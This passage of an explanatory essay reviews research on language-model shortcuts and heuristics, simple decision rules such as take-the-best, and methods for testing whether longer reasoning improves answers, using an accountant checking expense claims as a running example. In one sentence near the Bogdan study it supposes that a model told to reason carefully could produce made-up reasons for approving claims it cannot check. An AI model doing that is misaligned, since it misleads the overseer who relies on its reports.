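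More than one explanation may be consistent with the results of such interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different sub-networks could reproduce the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the same causal tests. There is little reason to expect a unique explanation in a network with billions of connections. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own method, which sorted neurons into patterns that people find easy to recognise. The models they studied also read a number like 226 as one token, and a model that reads it digit by digit may calculate differently.

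If the accountant rents a model whose inner workings the developer keeps private, she can't do any of this and has to rely on the claims she invented.

### How models compare quantities

A study from June 2026 uses both kinds of evidence on one question. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The full computation converts both to the same unit. The researchers measured how close each comparison was with a margin in base-10 logarithms:

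margin = (log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04. It is negative because the second quantity is larger, and close to zero because the difference is small. The models were accurate when the margin was large in either direction but much less accurate when it was near zero.

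That pattern alone doesn't reveal the rule, because a model that converted the units imprecisely would also make mistakes on close comparisons. The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, using different information for each rival explanation. These results are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The percentages show how much of the variation in its preferences each explanation accounted for on new examples. A comparison counts as close if the larger quantity is no more than about 1.6 times the smaller.

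| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The exact differences in number and in unit size | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

Across all comparisons, the true margin between the two quantities explains the model's answers quite well, as it would for any model that is usually right. On close comparisons it explains almost nothing, while two crude facts, which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit, explain three quarters of the variation. A rule that uses only those facts must give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both cases the first quantity has the larger number and the smaller unit. But 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm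 is longer, so the rule must get one of them wrong.

Sasaki and colleagues repeated the analysis with more flexible prediction methods. With one of these methods, the true margin predicted better than the heuristics across all comparisons combined, but it still predicted poorly on the close ones, so the case for heuristics depends on the close comparisons. Cruder cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, explained at most 19% of the variation in the close comparisons.

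They then replaced the part of the model's internal state that tracked the difference between the numbers with the same part from another comparison, and did the same for the difference between the units, using a third comparison. The model's answers followed this new combination more reliably than they followed swaps of the parts that tracked the converted quantities, or the separate numbers and units. But the answers also followed those other swaps more often than chance, so the model represented that information to some extent too.

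The researchers caution that their explanation was the best of the handful they compared, and that the model may also use exact computation alongside the heuristics. They also studied only short, direct answers. When they gave such questions to a reasoning model from the same family, it often converted the units correctly in writing. When one quantity was much larger, it sometimes just wrote that and skipped the conversion, which was unnecessary in those cases.

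### When the setting changes

If a cue agrees with the right answer throughout training, nothing in training pushes a model to learn anything else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small models to evaluate nested expressions such as "double 2, square the result, add 1", keeping only the last digit at each stage. Ordinary models received all the working so far as one long chain of thought, while recursive models received only the current sub-problem and the answers to any smaller problems inside it.

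The researchers planted a signal in the working that was visible only to the ordinary models. In one version, an intermediate value always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. Across six versions with different signals, the ordinary models scored at least 99.7% when the signal held and 0.3% to 14.7% when it was broken. The recursive models scored 86.0% to 99.7% on the same broken cases.

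The errors show what the ordinary models had learned. In the version with the intermediate value, they gave that value as their answer 92.7% of the time. Answers matched the signal less often in other versions. In one, 79.7% matched it and only 1% were correct, so about a fifth fit neither rule.

One proposed explanation is that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the examples. Suppose a program must learn to recognise a run of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, but is trained only on strings of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorising them is simpler than counting and works perfectly on the training strings, but it fails on 000111. A long chain of thought makes the problem worse in one respect, because it contains more text in which a misleading pattern can occur.

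Accuracy also collapsed without a planted signal. When training included only examples with up to 595 tokens of working, the ordinary models' accuracy fell from 99.6% just below that length to 79.0% just above it, and to 24.5% when the working was a quarter to a half longer than anything in training. The recursive models stayed above 99% over the same range. These were tiny models on an artificial task, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. But the results show that a model can score almost perfectly on familiar problems while using a rule that fails on most problems that need much longer working.

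The effect is milder in ordinary English. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) pairs sentences containing nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with sentences of the same structure about unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A reader who knows what cats and dogs do can guess who meowed, but needs the grammar to work out who seated whom.

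Three models answered questions about such sentences without a chain of thought. With one or two nested clauses, they did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the average gap was more than nine points. On the easiest questions about the deepest sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.9% for plausible events and 43.0% for implausible ones. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. So it relied on plausibility mainly when it couldn't work through the grammar before answering, although reasoning helped the other two models more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Plausibility could also lower accuracy. When asked for the consequences of somebody's involvement, the models were right 14.8% of the time on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones.

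The matched sentences differ in their nouns and verbs, and in how often those words occur together, so the gap measures reliance on familiar associations in general. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that deep nesting hardly ever occurs in natural writing. They compare their test to the extreme loads engineers use to find where a structure breaks.

Models can also take a shortcut on questions that join two facts. To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But her name and "United States" appear together so often in its training data that it may go straight from one to the other. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when such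 factual shortcuts are removed. They conclude that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory.

That conclusion is too sweeping for some kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a substitute for the models' unpublished training data. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier test were open to shortcuts. Models had to answer the filtered questions without first writing down the linking fact. When the link was a country, the best models still combined two facts they knew in about 80% of cases. When it was a year, as in the Olympics question, they did so in only 5% or 6%. When models wrote out the steps, their results were much higher and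 more even.

Whether a factual shortcut matters depends on how the model is used. Someone asking a quiz question about the Olympics gets the right answer with or without the shortcut, but the shortcut can cause errors after somebody corrects a fact inside the model. Pan and colleagues cite work that traces many failed corrections to neurons linking the subject directly to the final answer. A model with these neurons can have the new fact and still give the old answer to a question that depends on it.

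### Predictable failures and what they cost

An overseer can tolerate a rule that fails if she knows in advance where it will fail. To check this, she can write down which new cases the suspected rule should get right and which it should get wrong before running the model. If nearly all the errors fall where she expected, she knows the rule's limit. That knowledge is useful if she can also recognise the dangerous cases without doing the full computation. Comparing quantities comes close to this ideal. The warning sign, a larger number with a smaller unit, is easy to see, and the comparison is risky only when the larger number roughly offsets the smaller unit.

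Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, not fewer as the researchers had thought possible, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. A user who sees only the problem can't tell that this support will fall short, and would do better to use a calculator.

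Whether an overseer can predict a model's failures can depend on whether they know the rule it uses. The models with a planted signal failed in a perfectly regular way, but only someone who knew the signal could have foreseen the failures. Anyone else would have seen scores near 100% and then a collapse.

Even a predictable failure needs weighing. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, includes a category of riddles like the one about the car wash, on which models averaged 40%. Yet the obvious answer to such a riddle would be right in most situations that sound similar, because people with somewhere to go 50 metres away should usually walk. A test made up only of exceptions can give a score of zero to a rule that is right 95 times in 100. The score becomes informative once each kind of case has its proper weight:

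expected loss per case = the sum, over all kinds of case, of (share of cases × error rate × cost of an error)

Suppose the accountant's tests confirm that the model uses the round-figure rule. Her files for last year hold 10,000 claims. In 150 of them, the total was not round and was too high by $18 on average. The model would have approved them all, at a cost of $2,700. Another 400 had correct round totals, which the model would have sent back for a clerk to check at $3 each, costing $1,200. The shortcut would have cost $3,900 in total, or 39 cents a claim, which she can compare with the cost of having the model add up each claim.

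In two situations, the past frequency of a failure is a poor guide to its importance. First, employees who discover the rule can exploit it, so a failure that people can provoke deserves more weight than its past frequency would justify. Second, a year's files may contain no example of a rare but expensive mistake. If someone misplaces a decimal point and claims $4,120.50 instead of $412.05, the rule approves it, and that one claim costs almost as much as all the other errors of the year.

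## Checking whether the problem favours a simple rule

The accountant put the cost of the round-figure rule at 39 cents a claim, treating the rule as a shortcut that loses some accuracy to save effort. Sometimes, though, a method that uses less information or computation is more accurate than one that uses more, which psychologists call a less-is-more effect. Gigerenzer (2008) lists the common view that heuristics are always second best as a misunderstanding. Whether a less-is-more effect can occur depends on the problem, and a few facts about the problem often settle this before anyone runs a test.

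### Take-the-best, tallying and recognition

Take-the-best is a rule for choosing between two options. It needs a list of cues ranked by validity, which is the share of cases a cue decides correctly among those it decides:

validity = correct decisions ÷ (correct decisions + wrong decisions)

A cue decides a case only if it differs between the two options. The rule then works as follows:

1. Look at the most valid cue that you haven't used yet.
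2. If it differs between the options, choose the option it favours and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go back to step 1. If no cues are left, guess.

Suppose the accountant has time to recheck one of two claims by hand and wants to choose the one with the larger error. She has learned four yes-or-no cues from past claims, and a "yes" on any of them suggests a larger error.

| Cue | Validity | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
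|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts are missing | 95% | no | no | yes |
| Some amounts are in foreign currency | 75% | yes | no | no |
| More than ten items | 60% | no | yes | yes |
| Filed on the last day of the month | 55% | no | yes | yes |

Claims A and B both have all their receipts, so she moves to the next cue, foreign currency. It favours A, so she rechecks A without looking at the other two cues, both of which favour B. When she compares A and C, the receipts alone favour C, so she rechecks C.

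Tallying ignores the ranking and counts the cues in favour of each option, so it would pick B over A by two to one. It gives every cue equal weight, and Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that equal weights can predict better than weights calculated to fit past data. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, call the study of when this happens one of the first lines of research into ecological rationality.

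The recognition heuristic, which did well at Wimbledon, picks the option you have heard of if you have heard of only one. It can produce a less-is-more effect. Suppose a woman is shown random pairs from a list of 100 cities and has to say which city in each pair is larger. When she recognises only one, picking it is right 80% of the time. When she recognises both, she relies on what she knows about them and is right 60% of the time. When she recognises neither, she guesses. If she recognises all 100 cities, she scores 60%. If she recognises only 50, about half the pairs contain exactly one city she recognises, and her score rises to about 68%. The advantage depends on recognition being a better guide than her knowledge. If both were right 60% of the time, she would score highest by recognising every city.

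Real-world tests of the recognition heuristic can be hard to interpret. Collins's review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* describes an experiment in which researchers built share portfolios from companies that people recognised. The portfolios beat the market indices in most cases, but not when Americans chose American shares. The researchers noted that this was a single experiment in a rising market.

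### Contests on new data

A fair comparison of simple and complex methods has to distinguish predicting new cases from fitting known ones. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue its own weight and chooses the weights that best match the known cases, so it is bound to score well on them. Researchers use cross-validation to measure prediction. They split the data at random, fit each method to one part, score it on the other, and average the results over many such splits.

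Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the best-known contest of this kind in 1999. It covered 20 environments, and Collins notes in *Model complexity* that these included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. Each method learned from half of the cases, then predicted which of two items in the other half scored higher.

| Method | Cues looked up per decision | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
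|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best of the three on the cases it had learned from and the worst on new ones. Take-the-best was the most accurate on new cases and used fewer than a third as many cues. However, the differences on new cases are only a few points, and plain regression is a weak baseline when there are few cases to learn from.

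Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, therefore compared take-the-best with stronger methods from machine learning. These included decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer from the most similar past case. Take-the-best was better at predicting which of two German cities has more people at most training sample sizes. They also built a more careful version of take-the-best that ranked each cue by what it added to the cues already consulted. This version did worse than the original, which ranks each cue separately, because its ranking depended more on chance patterns in the sample.

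A simple rule can win on some datasets and lose on others. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, compared their version of take-the-best with logistic regression, a relative of multiple regression for yes-or-no outcomes, on 1,000 random splits of each of four datasets. Take-the-best won on homelessness, professors' salaries and city sizes. On the fuel consumption of cars, logistic regression won at every training sample size except the smallest, partly because the cues were measurements such as weight. Two cars almost never weigh exactly the same, so the first cue nearly always decided the comparison, even when the difference was trivial. When Peltola and colleagues let the rule learn how big a difference should count, it did much better on cars but slightly worse on homelessness and salaries.

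### Why ignoring information can help

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain these results with a standard formula from statistics:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The error here is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If many accountants each drew their own sample of past claims and used it to tune the same method, bias would be the gap between their average prediction and the best possible one. Variance would be how much their predictions scatter because their samples differ. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A method with many adjustable weights can fit the true pattern closely, which keeps bias low, but it also fits chance patterns in its sample, which raises variance.

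Suppose the accountant wants to predict the size of the error in a claim from nine cues that are unrelated to one another. The noise has variance 1, and she has n past claims to learn from. The full model estimates a weight for each of the nine cues. It has no bias, but each weight adds 1/n to the variance, for a total of 9/n. A simple rule uses only the strongest cue. Its variance is 1/n, and leaving out the other eight cues gives it a squared bias of 0.20. The noise adds 1 to both errors, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

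| Past claims (n) | Full model: 9/n | One-cue rule: 0.20 + 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

With 20 past claims, the simple rule has a smaller error than the full model, even though it ignores relevant information. The errors are equal at 40 claims, and beyond that the full model's is smaller. The simple rule's error can't fall below 0.20, however much data is available. The simple rule can therefore be the better choice for a new company, while an old company with a large archive can do better with the full model.

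### Conditions that favour simple rules

The formula suggests that the accountant should look for scarce data, the most obvious condition that favours a simple rule. Data is scarce when there are few past cases per weight to be estimated, so 200 cases are plenty for two cues but few for 100. A lot of noise also favours the simple rule, because it too makes every weight harder to estimate.

Redundant cues favour simple rules in two ways. First, if long claims are nearly always the ones with foreign currency, the second cue adds little once she has used the first, so leaving it out causes hardly any bias. Second, the overlap makes it hard to estimate a separate weight for each cue, so regression weights can change a great deal from sample to sample.

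A dominant cue also keeps the bias small. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, list three conditions under which a rule that goes through cues in order has no more bias than a rule that weighs and adds them all. Any one of the three is enough, and the table of claims happens to illustrate each of them:

- Dominance: one option is at least as good on every cue. Claim C has a "yes" wherever claim B has one, so no sensible weights could favour B.
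- Cumulative dominance: one option is never behind in the running total, counted from the most important cue down. Claim C loses to claim A on foreign currency, but its running total is 1, 1, 2, 3 against 0, 1, 1, 1.
- Noncompensatory weights: each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together. Only this can save take-the-best between A and B, because B overtakes A in the running total.

To check the last condition, she can turn the validities into odds, provided that the cues err independently. A validity of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A. The two weaker cues have odds of 1.5 to 1 and about 1.22 to 1 in favour of B, which multiply to about 1.83 to 1. A is therefore more likely even if she uses all the cues. If all three cues had a validity of 70%, the odds for each would be about 2.33 to 1. Whenever the other two both favoured the opposite answer, they would outweigh the first, and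 take-the-best would be right only about 30% of the time.

In 2013, Özgür Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 real datasets and found that they were very common. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report that in the median dataset, a rule that went through the cues in order did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases. That is good evidence that simple rules often lose no accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, which would also require variance to make the complex method less accurate.

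Finally, simple rules can do better when the world is changing, because a method that fits the past closely also fits patterns that are about to end. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many doctor's visits in the United States were due to flu. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2021) compared it with a rule that repeated the latest official figure. The rule made smaller errors, although it used one number and Google's method used an enormous number of searches. Using only the newest figure helped because the rule then adjusted every week. But change can also destroy the regularity that a simple rule depends on, as introducing a fixed daily allowance would do to the round-figure rule.

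A simple rule is harder to defend when people can react to it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that heuristics would survive among competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues reply that uncertainty about other people is a reason for simplicity. Game theory's standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, is the best way to play only if the opponent plays it too. A player who can't tell what the opponent will do may be better off picking the move with the highest average payoff. This reply is reasonable for the games they discuss, in which the players meet once. It fits the accountant's employees less well, because they file claims every month and have time to work out what gets approved.

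### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules win such contests but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is what a reasoner assumes before seeing the data. A strong prior takes a lot of data to overturn. They proved that Bayesian inference becomes take-the-best or tallying when certain priors become infinitely strong. By varying the strength of the prior, they obtained a range of methods with a heuristic at one end and ordinary regression at the other. In all their simulations, the best method was between these two.

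The example with nine cues shows why. At 40 past claims, the full model and the one-cue rule both have an error of 0.225. If the accountant instead keeps all nine cues but halves the estimated weights of the eight weaker ones, she misses only half of their effect, so the squared bias is a quarter of the one-cue rule's 0.20, or 0.05. The variance from those eight weights is also 0.05, a quarter of the full model's 0.20. The strongest cue still adds 0.025, for a total of 0.125, a little over half the error of either alternative. At 20 claims, the best choice is to cut the eight weights to a third, which gives an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the one-cue rule. The best fraction gets smaller as data become scarcer, but it never reaches zero. On this view, take-the-best succeeds because it builds in the roughly correct assumption that the best cue matters far more than the rest.

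In practice, the advantage of down-weighting is less certain than it is in this example. Halving the weights was right only because the example fixes how much the weaker cues matter. The accountant would have to estimate that from the same 40 claims, and a bad estimate would lose her some of the benefit. Down-weighting also requires her to collect all nine cues for every claim. Parpart and colleagues say they set such effort aside, so their result concerns accuracy and doesn't establish which method is best when effort also matters.

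The simple rule also takes work that is easy to overlook, because somebody must first put the cues in order. Peltola and colleagues use Bayesian methods to infer the order of the cues and the direction of each. With four cues there are 384 possible combinations, and with nine there are about 186 million. The ordinary form of take-the-best avoids this search by ranking each cue separately, but it still needs past cases with known outcomes. A language model has already learned much of what it needs to rank cues from its training texts, which may or may not resemble the problem at hand.

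The reply gives an overseer another option when a model predicts badly after considering every cue. She can tell the model to rely mainly on the best cue before she forbids it to look at the others.

### What carries over to language models

All of these contests involve learning from a sample. The complex method loses because it has to estimate many weights from few cases, while a simple rule has fewer weights to get wrong. Many of the tasks people give to language models don't require this kind of estimation. When a model checks whether nine items add up to a claimed total, the claim contains everything that determines the answer, with no noise, and every item has a known weight of one. Ignoring eight of the items would add bias without reducing estimation variance.

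So the round-figure rule cannot be more accurate than correct addition, however few claims the company has on file. It may still be worth using because it saves tokens, or because the model's errors in addition can build up over a long calculation. But take-the-best won the 1999 contest for a different reason and on a different kind of problem, so that result does not support a model's use of a shortcut in arithmetic.

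The evidence is more relevant if the accountant asks the model to predict which employees are likely to overstate their expenses next month, because the answer isn't in the claims. If she puts 20 past claims into the prompt, with nine facts about each and a note of whether it turned out to be wrong, the model has to learn from a small sample and may mistake chance patterns for real ones. But it also has an advantage over regression, because its training has given it some idea of which facts matter. She can't work out from theory alone how these effects balance, but she can test it. She can hide the outcomes of half her past claims and have the model predict them, once with all nine facts and once with only the best one or two. She can then repeat the test with different halves and with more examples in the prompt. If the shorter list predicts better with 20 examples and worse with 200, her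 results match the pattern in the table above.

Using fewer cues is different from writing fewer tokens. A model can weigh nine cues in one sentence or write two pages about one cue. An experiment that shortens the chain of thought therefore doesn't test take-the-best unless it also establishes which cues the model used.

### Free Energy Heuristics

Bogdan makes the most direct attempt to connect the two. The paper's theory concerns a reasoner who is unsure how reliable its own evidence is. Each new cue tells the reasoner something about the answer, and also changes its estimate of its own reliability. The theory counts that change as a cost:

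net benefit of the next cue = expected information about the answer − expected information about one's own reliability

Each successive cue adds less information about the answer. If the reasoner is unsure enough about its own reliability, using another cue eventually does more harm than good, and the reasoner should stop there. In a simulation with 30 cues, the best number to use fell from all 30 when this uncertainty was low to five when it was extreme. The harm has nothing to do with time or money, so Bogdan predicts that simple rules should remain better on such problems even when computation is free. An account based on the time and money that thinking takes predicts that people and machines will drop their shortcuts as computation gets cheaper.

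Bogdan then proves that under certain conditions this reasoner always makes the same choice as take-the-best. The main condition is that each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together, as in the table of claims. But a reasoner who uses every cue would then make the same choice too, so the proof doesn't show that stopping early improves any decision. Bogdan points out that under this condition the answer doesn't depend on where the reasoner stops, but treats this as a strength of the result.

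The argument also depends on treating it as a drawback to learn that your judgment is less reliable than you thought, when learning this would normally seem useful. Bogdan acknowledges that the case for stopping early would disappear if we judged the reasoner by expected utility. And in a simpler version of the theory with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings. The mathematics shows that a reasoner with this particular aim would stop early, but it doesn't show whether a language model has, or should have, anything like that aim.

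The experiment is more informative than the proof. Bogdan gave 45 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Thirty-one of the questions were meant to be unanswerable. Most of these asked for forecasts of events with no close precedent, and the rest involved invented terms or the unknown intentions of other people. The other 14 questions were sums and probability problems with definite answers. Each model answered each question five times under each of five instructions, for a total of 7,875 responses. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps, and one set no limit.

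| Instruction | Correct on the uncertain questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy was on average 12.7 percentage points lower with the four kinds of reasoning than with direct answers. A statistical model that adjusted for differences among models and questions estimated the drop at 17.3 points, with a 95% chance that it was between 7.7 and 25.5. On the questions with definite answers, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Bogdan had published the test in advance and required a drop of more than six points, so nobody picked out this pattern afterwards.

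The study's main limit is how it defines a correct answer. On all 31 uncertain questions, the only answer marked as correct was "cannot be determined". One of the paper's sample forecasts is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. The answer will be known in a few years, and a good forecaster could already give odds. A model that concludes "no" might be making a better forecast than one that declines to answer, but the study marks it wrong. The study therefore measures whether models recognise questions they can't settle, whereas the contests between take-the-best and regression measured how accurately each method predicts.

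Some of the marking is also debatable. One question in the pilot study is whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on belongs to an invented type defined by an inequality. Bogdan treats "cannot be determined" as the insight gained from longer reasoning. The definition leaves one word unexplained, but every term of the sequence satisfies the inequality, so "yes" is at least as defensible.

The results also fit the theory less well than the headline figure does. Performance fell 10.6 points between a direct answer and three steps or fewer, but only another 2.1 points between there and about 15 steps. This looks more like an effect of reasoning at all than harm that grows with each extra cue. One explanation is that an instruction to think step by step implies that there is an answer to find.

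The models differed widely. The three Qwen models showed a clear loss. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed a loss, but neither result was conclusive on its own. Mistral's result was unclear, and Phi-3.5, the smallest model, did better when told to reason. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary from question to question, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the uncertain questions than on the others fell to 93.5%, just short of the study's 95% threshold. None of the seven was a reasoning model trained to work at length, so the study doesn't show whether such training makes the problem better or worse.

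Even so, the finding matters to anyone who relies on a model to flag questions it can't answer. Some expense claims can't be checked, for instance because a hotel bill is missing and the claim gives only a total. The right response is to point this out and request the bill. The accountant should include a few such claims in her test set and score them separately, because an instruction to reason carefully could improve the model's addition but also lead it to produce made-up reasons for approving claims it can't check.

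## Measuring whether more reasoning would have changed the answer

Whether 39 cents a claim is a lot to pay for the round-figure rule depends on how well the model would have done with more reasoning. The accountant could easily be misled if she tried to estimate this by checking whether long chains of thought in her records end in correct verdicts more often than short ones.

Researchers have related the length of a model's reasoning to its accuracy in four ways. They have compared different questions, compared several attempts at one question, set the amount of reasoning in advance, and cut individual chains of reasoning short to see what the model would have answered. Each later method removes a source of error that affects the earlier ones, but the last also adds new ones.

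### Comparing different questions

On many tests, models write longer chains of reasoning when they get the answer wrong. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models on MATH, a set of competition problems. One wrote an average of 2,460 tokens when it was right and 6,106 when it was wrong.

It is tempting to conclude that the model talks itself into errors. But hard problems cause both long chains and wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if longer reasoning always helped. Suppose the accountant's model handles 100 simple claims and 100 complicated ones, and usually reasons at length only about the complicated ones:

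| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Complicated claims | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) |
| All claims | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 67 of 100 right (67%) |

Longer reasoning does better on both kinds of claim, but it looks 13 points worse in the totals because most of the long chains are about complicated claims.

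Su and colleagues' data show that harder problems lead to longer chains of reasoning. They selected the MATH problems that the first model solved in all ten attempts. The first model wrote about 1,690 tokens when the second model also always solved the problem, and about 2,830 when the second model sometimes got it wrong. All of the first model's answers to these problems were correct, so errors can't explain the extra length.

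The same caution applies to curves that seem to show an ideal reasoning length. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), Rao, Han and Callison-Burch trained a small model to judge whether a document supports a claim, and sorted its outputs into ten groups by length. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups. They state that length is not the cause, since harder cases tend to have longer reasoning chains.

### Comparing several attempts at one question

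A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its reasoning chains for the same question can vary in length. Comparing these attempts keeps the difficulty of the question constant. In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, using questions from three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. For each question, they compared the attempt with the shortest chain, the one with the longest, and one picked at random.

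| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest chains beat random ones by 2.2 to 15.7 points, although they were 31% to 48% shorter. The smallest gain amounts to two of the 90 questions, but the longest chains did far worse in every case. On difficult science questions, the shortest chains were ahead by one to four points for three models and slightly behind for the fourth.

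This still doesn't show that stopping sooner would have helped. An attempt that starts badly may run longer, but it may also be one that would still be wrong if stopped early. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to mark a change of direction. R1-32B's correct chains on mathematics contained 95 of them on average, and its wrong chains contained 352.

Comparing attempts that follow the same plan can separate the effect of length from the effect of losing track of the problem. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired such attempts within each of 25 models, with the longer attempt at least 1.5 times the length of the shorter. Most of the apparent harm from length disappeared. Across 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer attempt was only 0.5 points less accurate on MATH problems. Across five models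 in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, it was 1.9 points more accurate, and the extra text in the winning attempts tended to contain checks of earlier work. Text that only elaborated or restated made no difference.

Other language models judged which attempts shared a plan, though a second judge gave similar results for the reasoning models. A more basic problem is that comparing attempts only within a single plan would miss any damage long reasoning does by leading a model to abandon a good plan for a bad one.

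Reasoning length also matters more on some questions than on others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each attempt with the typical length of correct attempts at the same question. Accuracy hardly varied with length on questions that were easy or too hard for the model. On questions the model could solve some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the typical length and dropped when attempts were shorter or longer than that.

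The shortest-chain result is useful regardless of what explains it. A user can start several attempts at once, wait for the first three to finish, and take a majority vote among those. Hassid and colleagues found this more accurate and up to a third faster than voting among all the attempts. However, the result only supports picking the shortest of 20 chains, and isn't evidence for telling a model to write a short one.

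### Setting the effort in advance

If an overseer decides how much reasoning the model does, hard questions and bad starts can't determine which answers fall in the long group. Bogdan did this in the experiment with instructions to reason in a few steps or many. An overseer can also do it with the effort settings that developers offer.

The effect of more reasoning varies widely by model and by type of problem. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high reasoning effort on the same 200 questions. High effort raised the model Sol's overall accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. With high effort, Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in loaded materials, though each of these figures is based on only ten questions.

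Differences in score between effort levels can be hard to tell from chance. *Bench the Weights* (2026) had AI agents find and repair faults in neural networks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28% at low effort, 23% at medium, 29% at high and 27% at the top setting. Its two runs at medium scored 18% and 28%, a wider gap than between any two effort levels, so a single run at each setting could have led to very different conclusions about whether more effort helped.

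An average can also hide changes in both directions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a model called Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort. Yet at medium effort it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. Some such losses will occur by chance, because a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at a question fails four in a row 32% of the time. The comparison also found that agents approached tasks differently at higher effort, so the setting changes more than the length of the reasoning.

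Changing the setting does not always change the amount of work a model does. In *Bench the Weights*, GPT-6.1 Terra used the full 25 minutes at every setting, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at the two lower settings and after 15 to 18 at the two higher ones.

Comparing effort settings is the most practical of the four methods, because the setting is what customers can control. Like OpenAI's guide, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) recommends the highest settings only where tests justify them. When GPT-5.2 went from medium to its top setting, it gained 1.5 points on a broad test of knowledge and lost 0.5 on a programming test. But these results are averages over separate chains, so they can't show whether the model had a right answer at some point in a particular chain and then lost it.

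### Cutting one chain short

To find that out, researchers interrupt the chain. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The model writes its full chain, and the researchers divide it into steps.
2. They keep the chain up to a certain step, delete the rest, and insert the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer.
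3. They record the answer the model gives, and do the same at the other steps.

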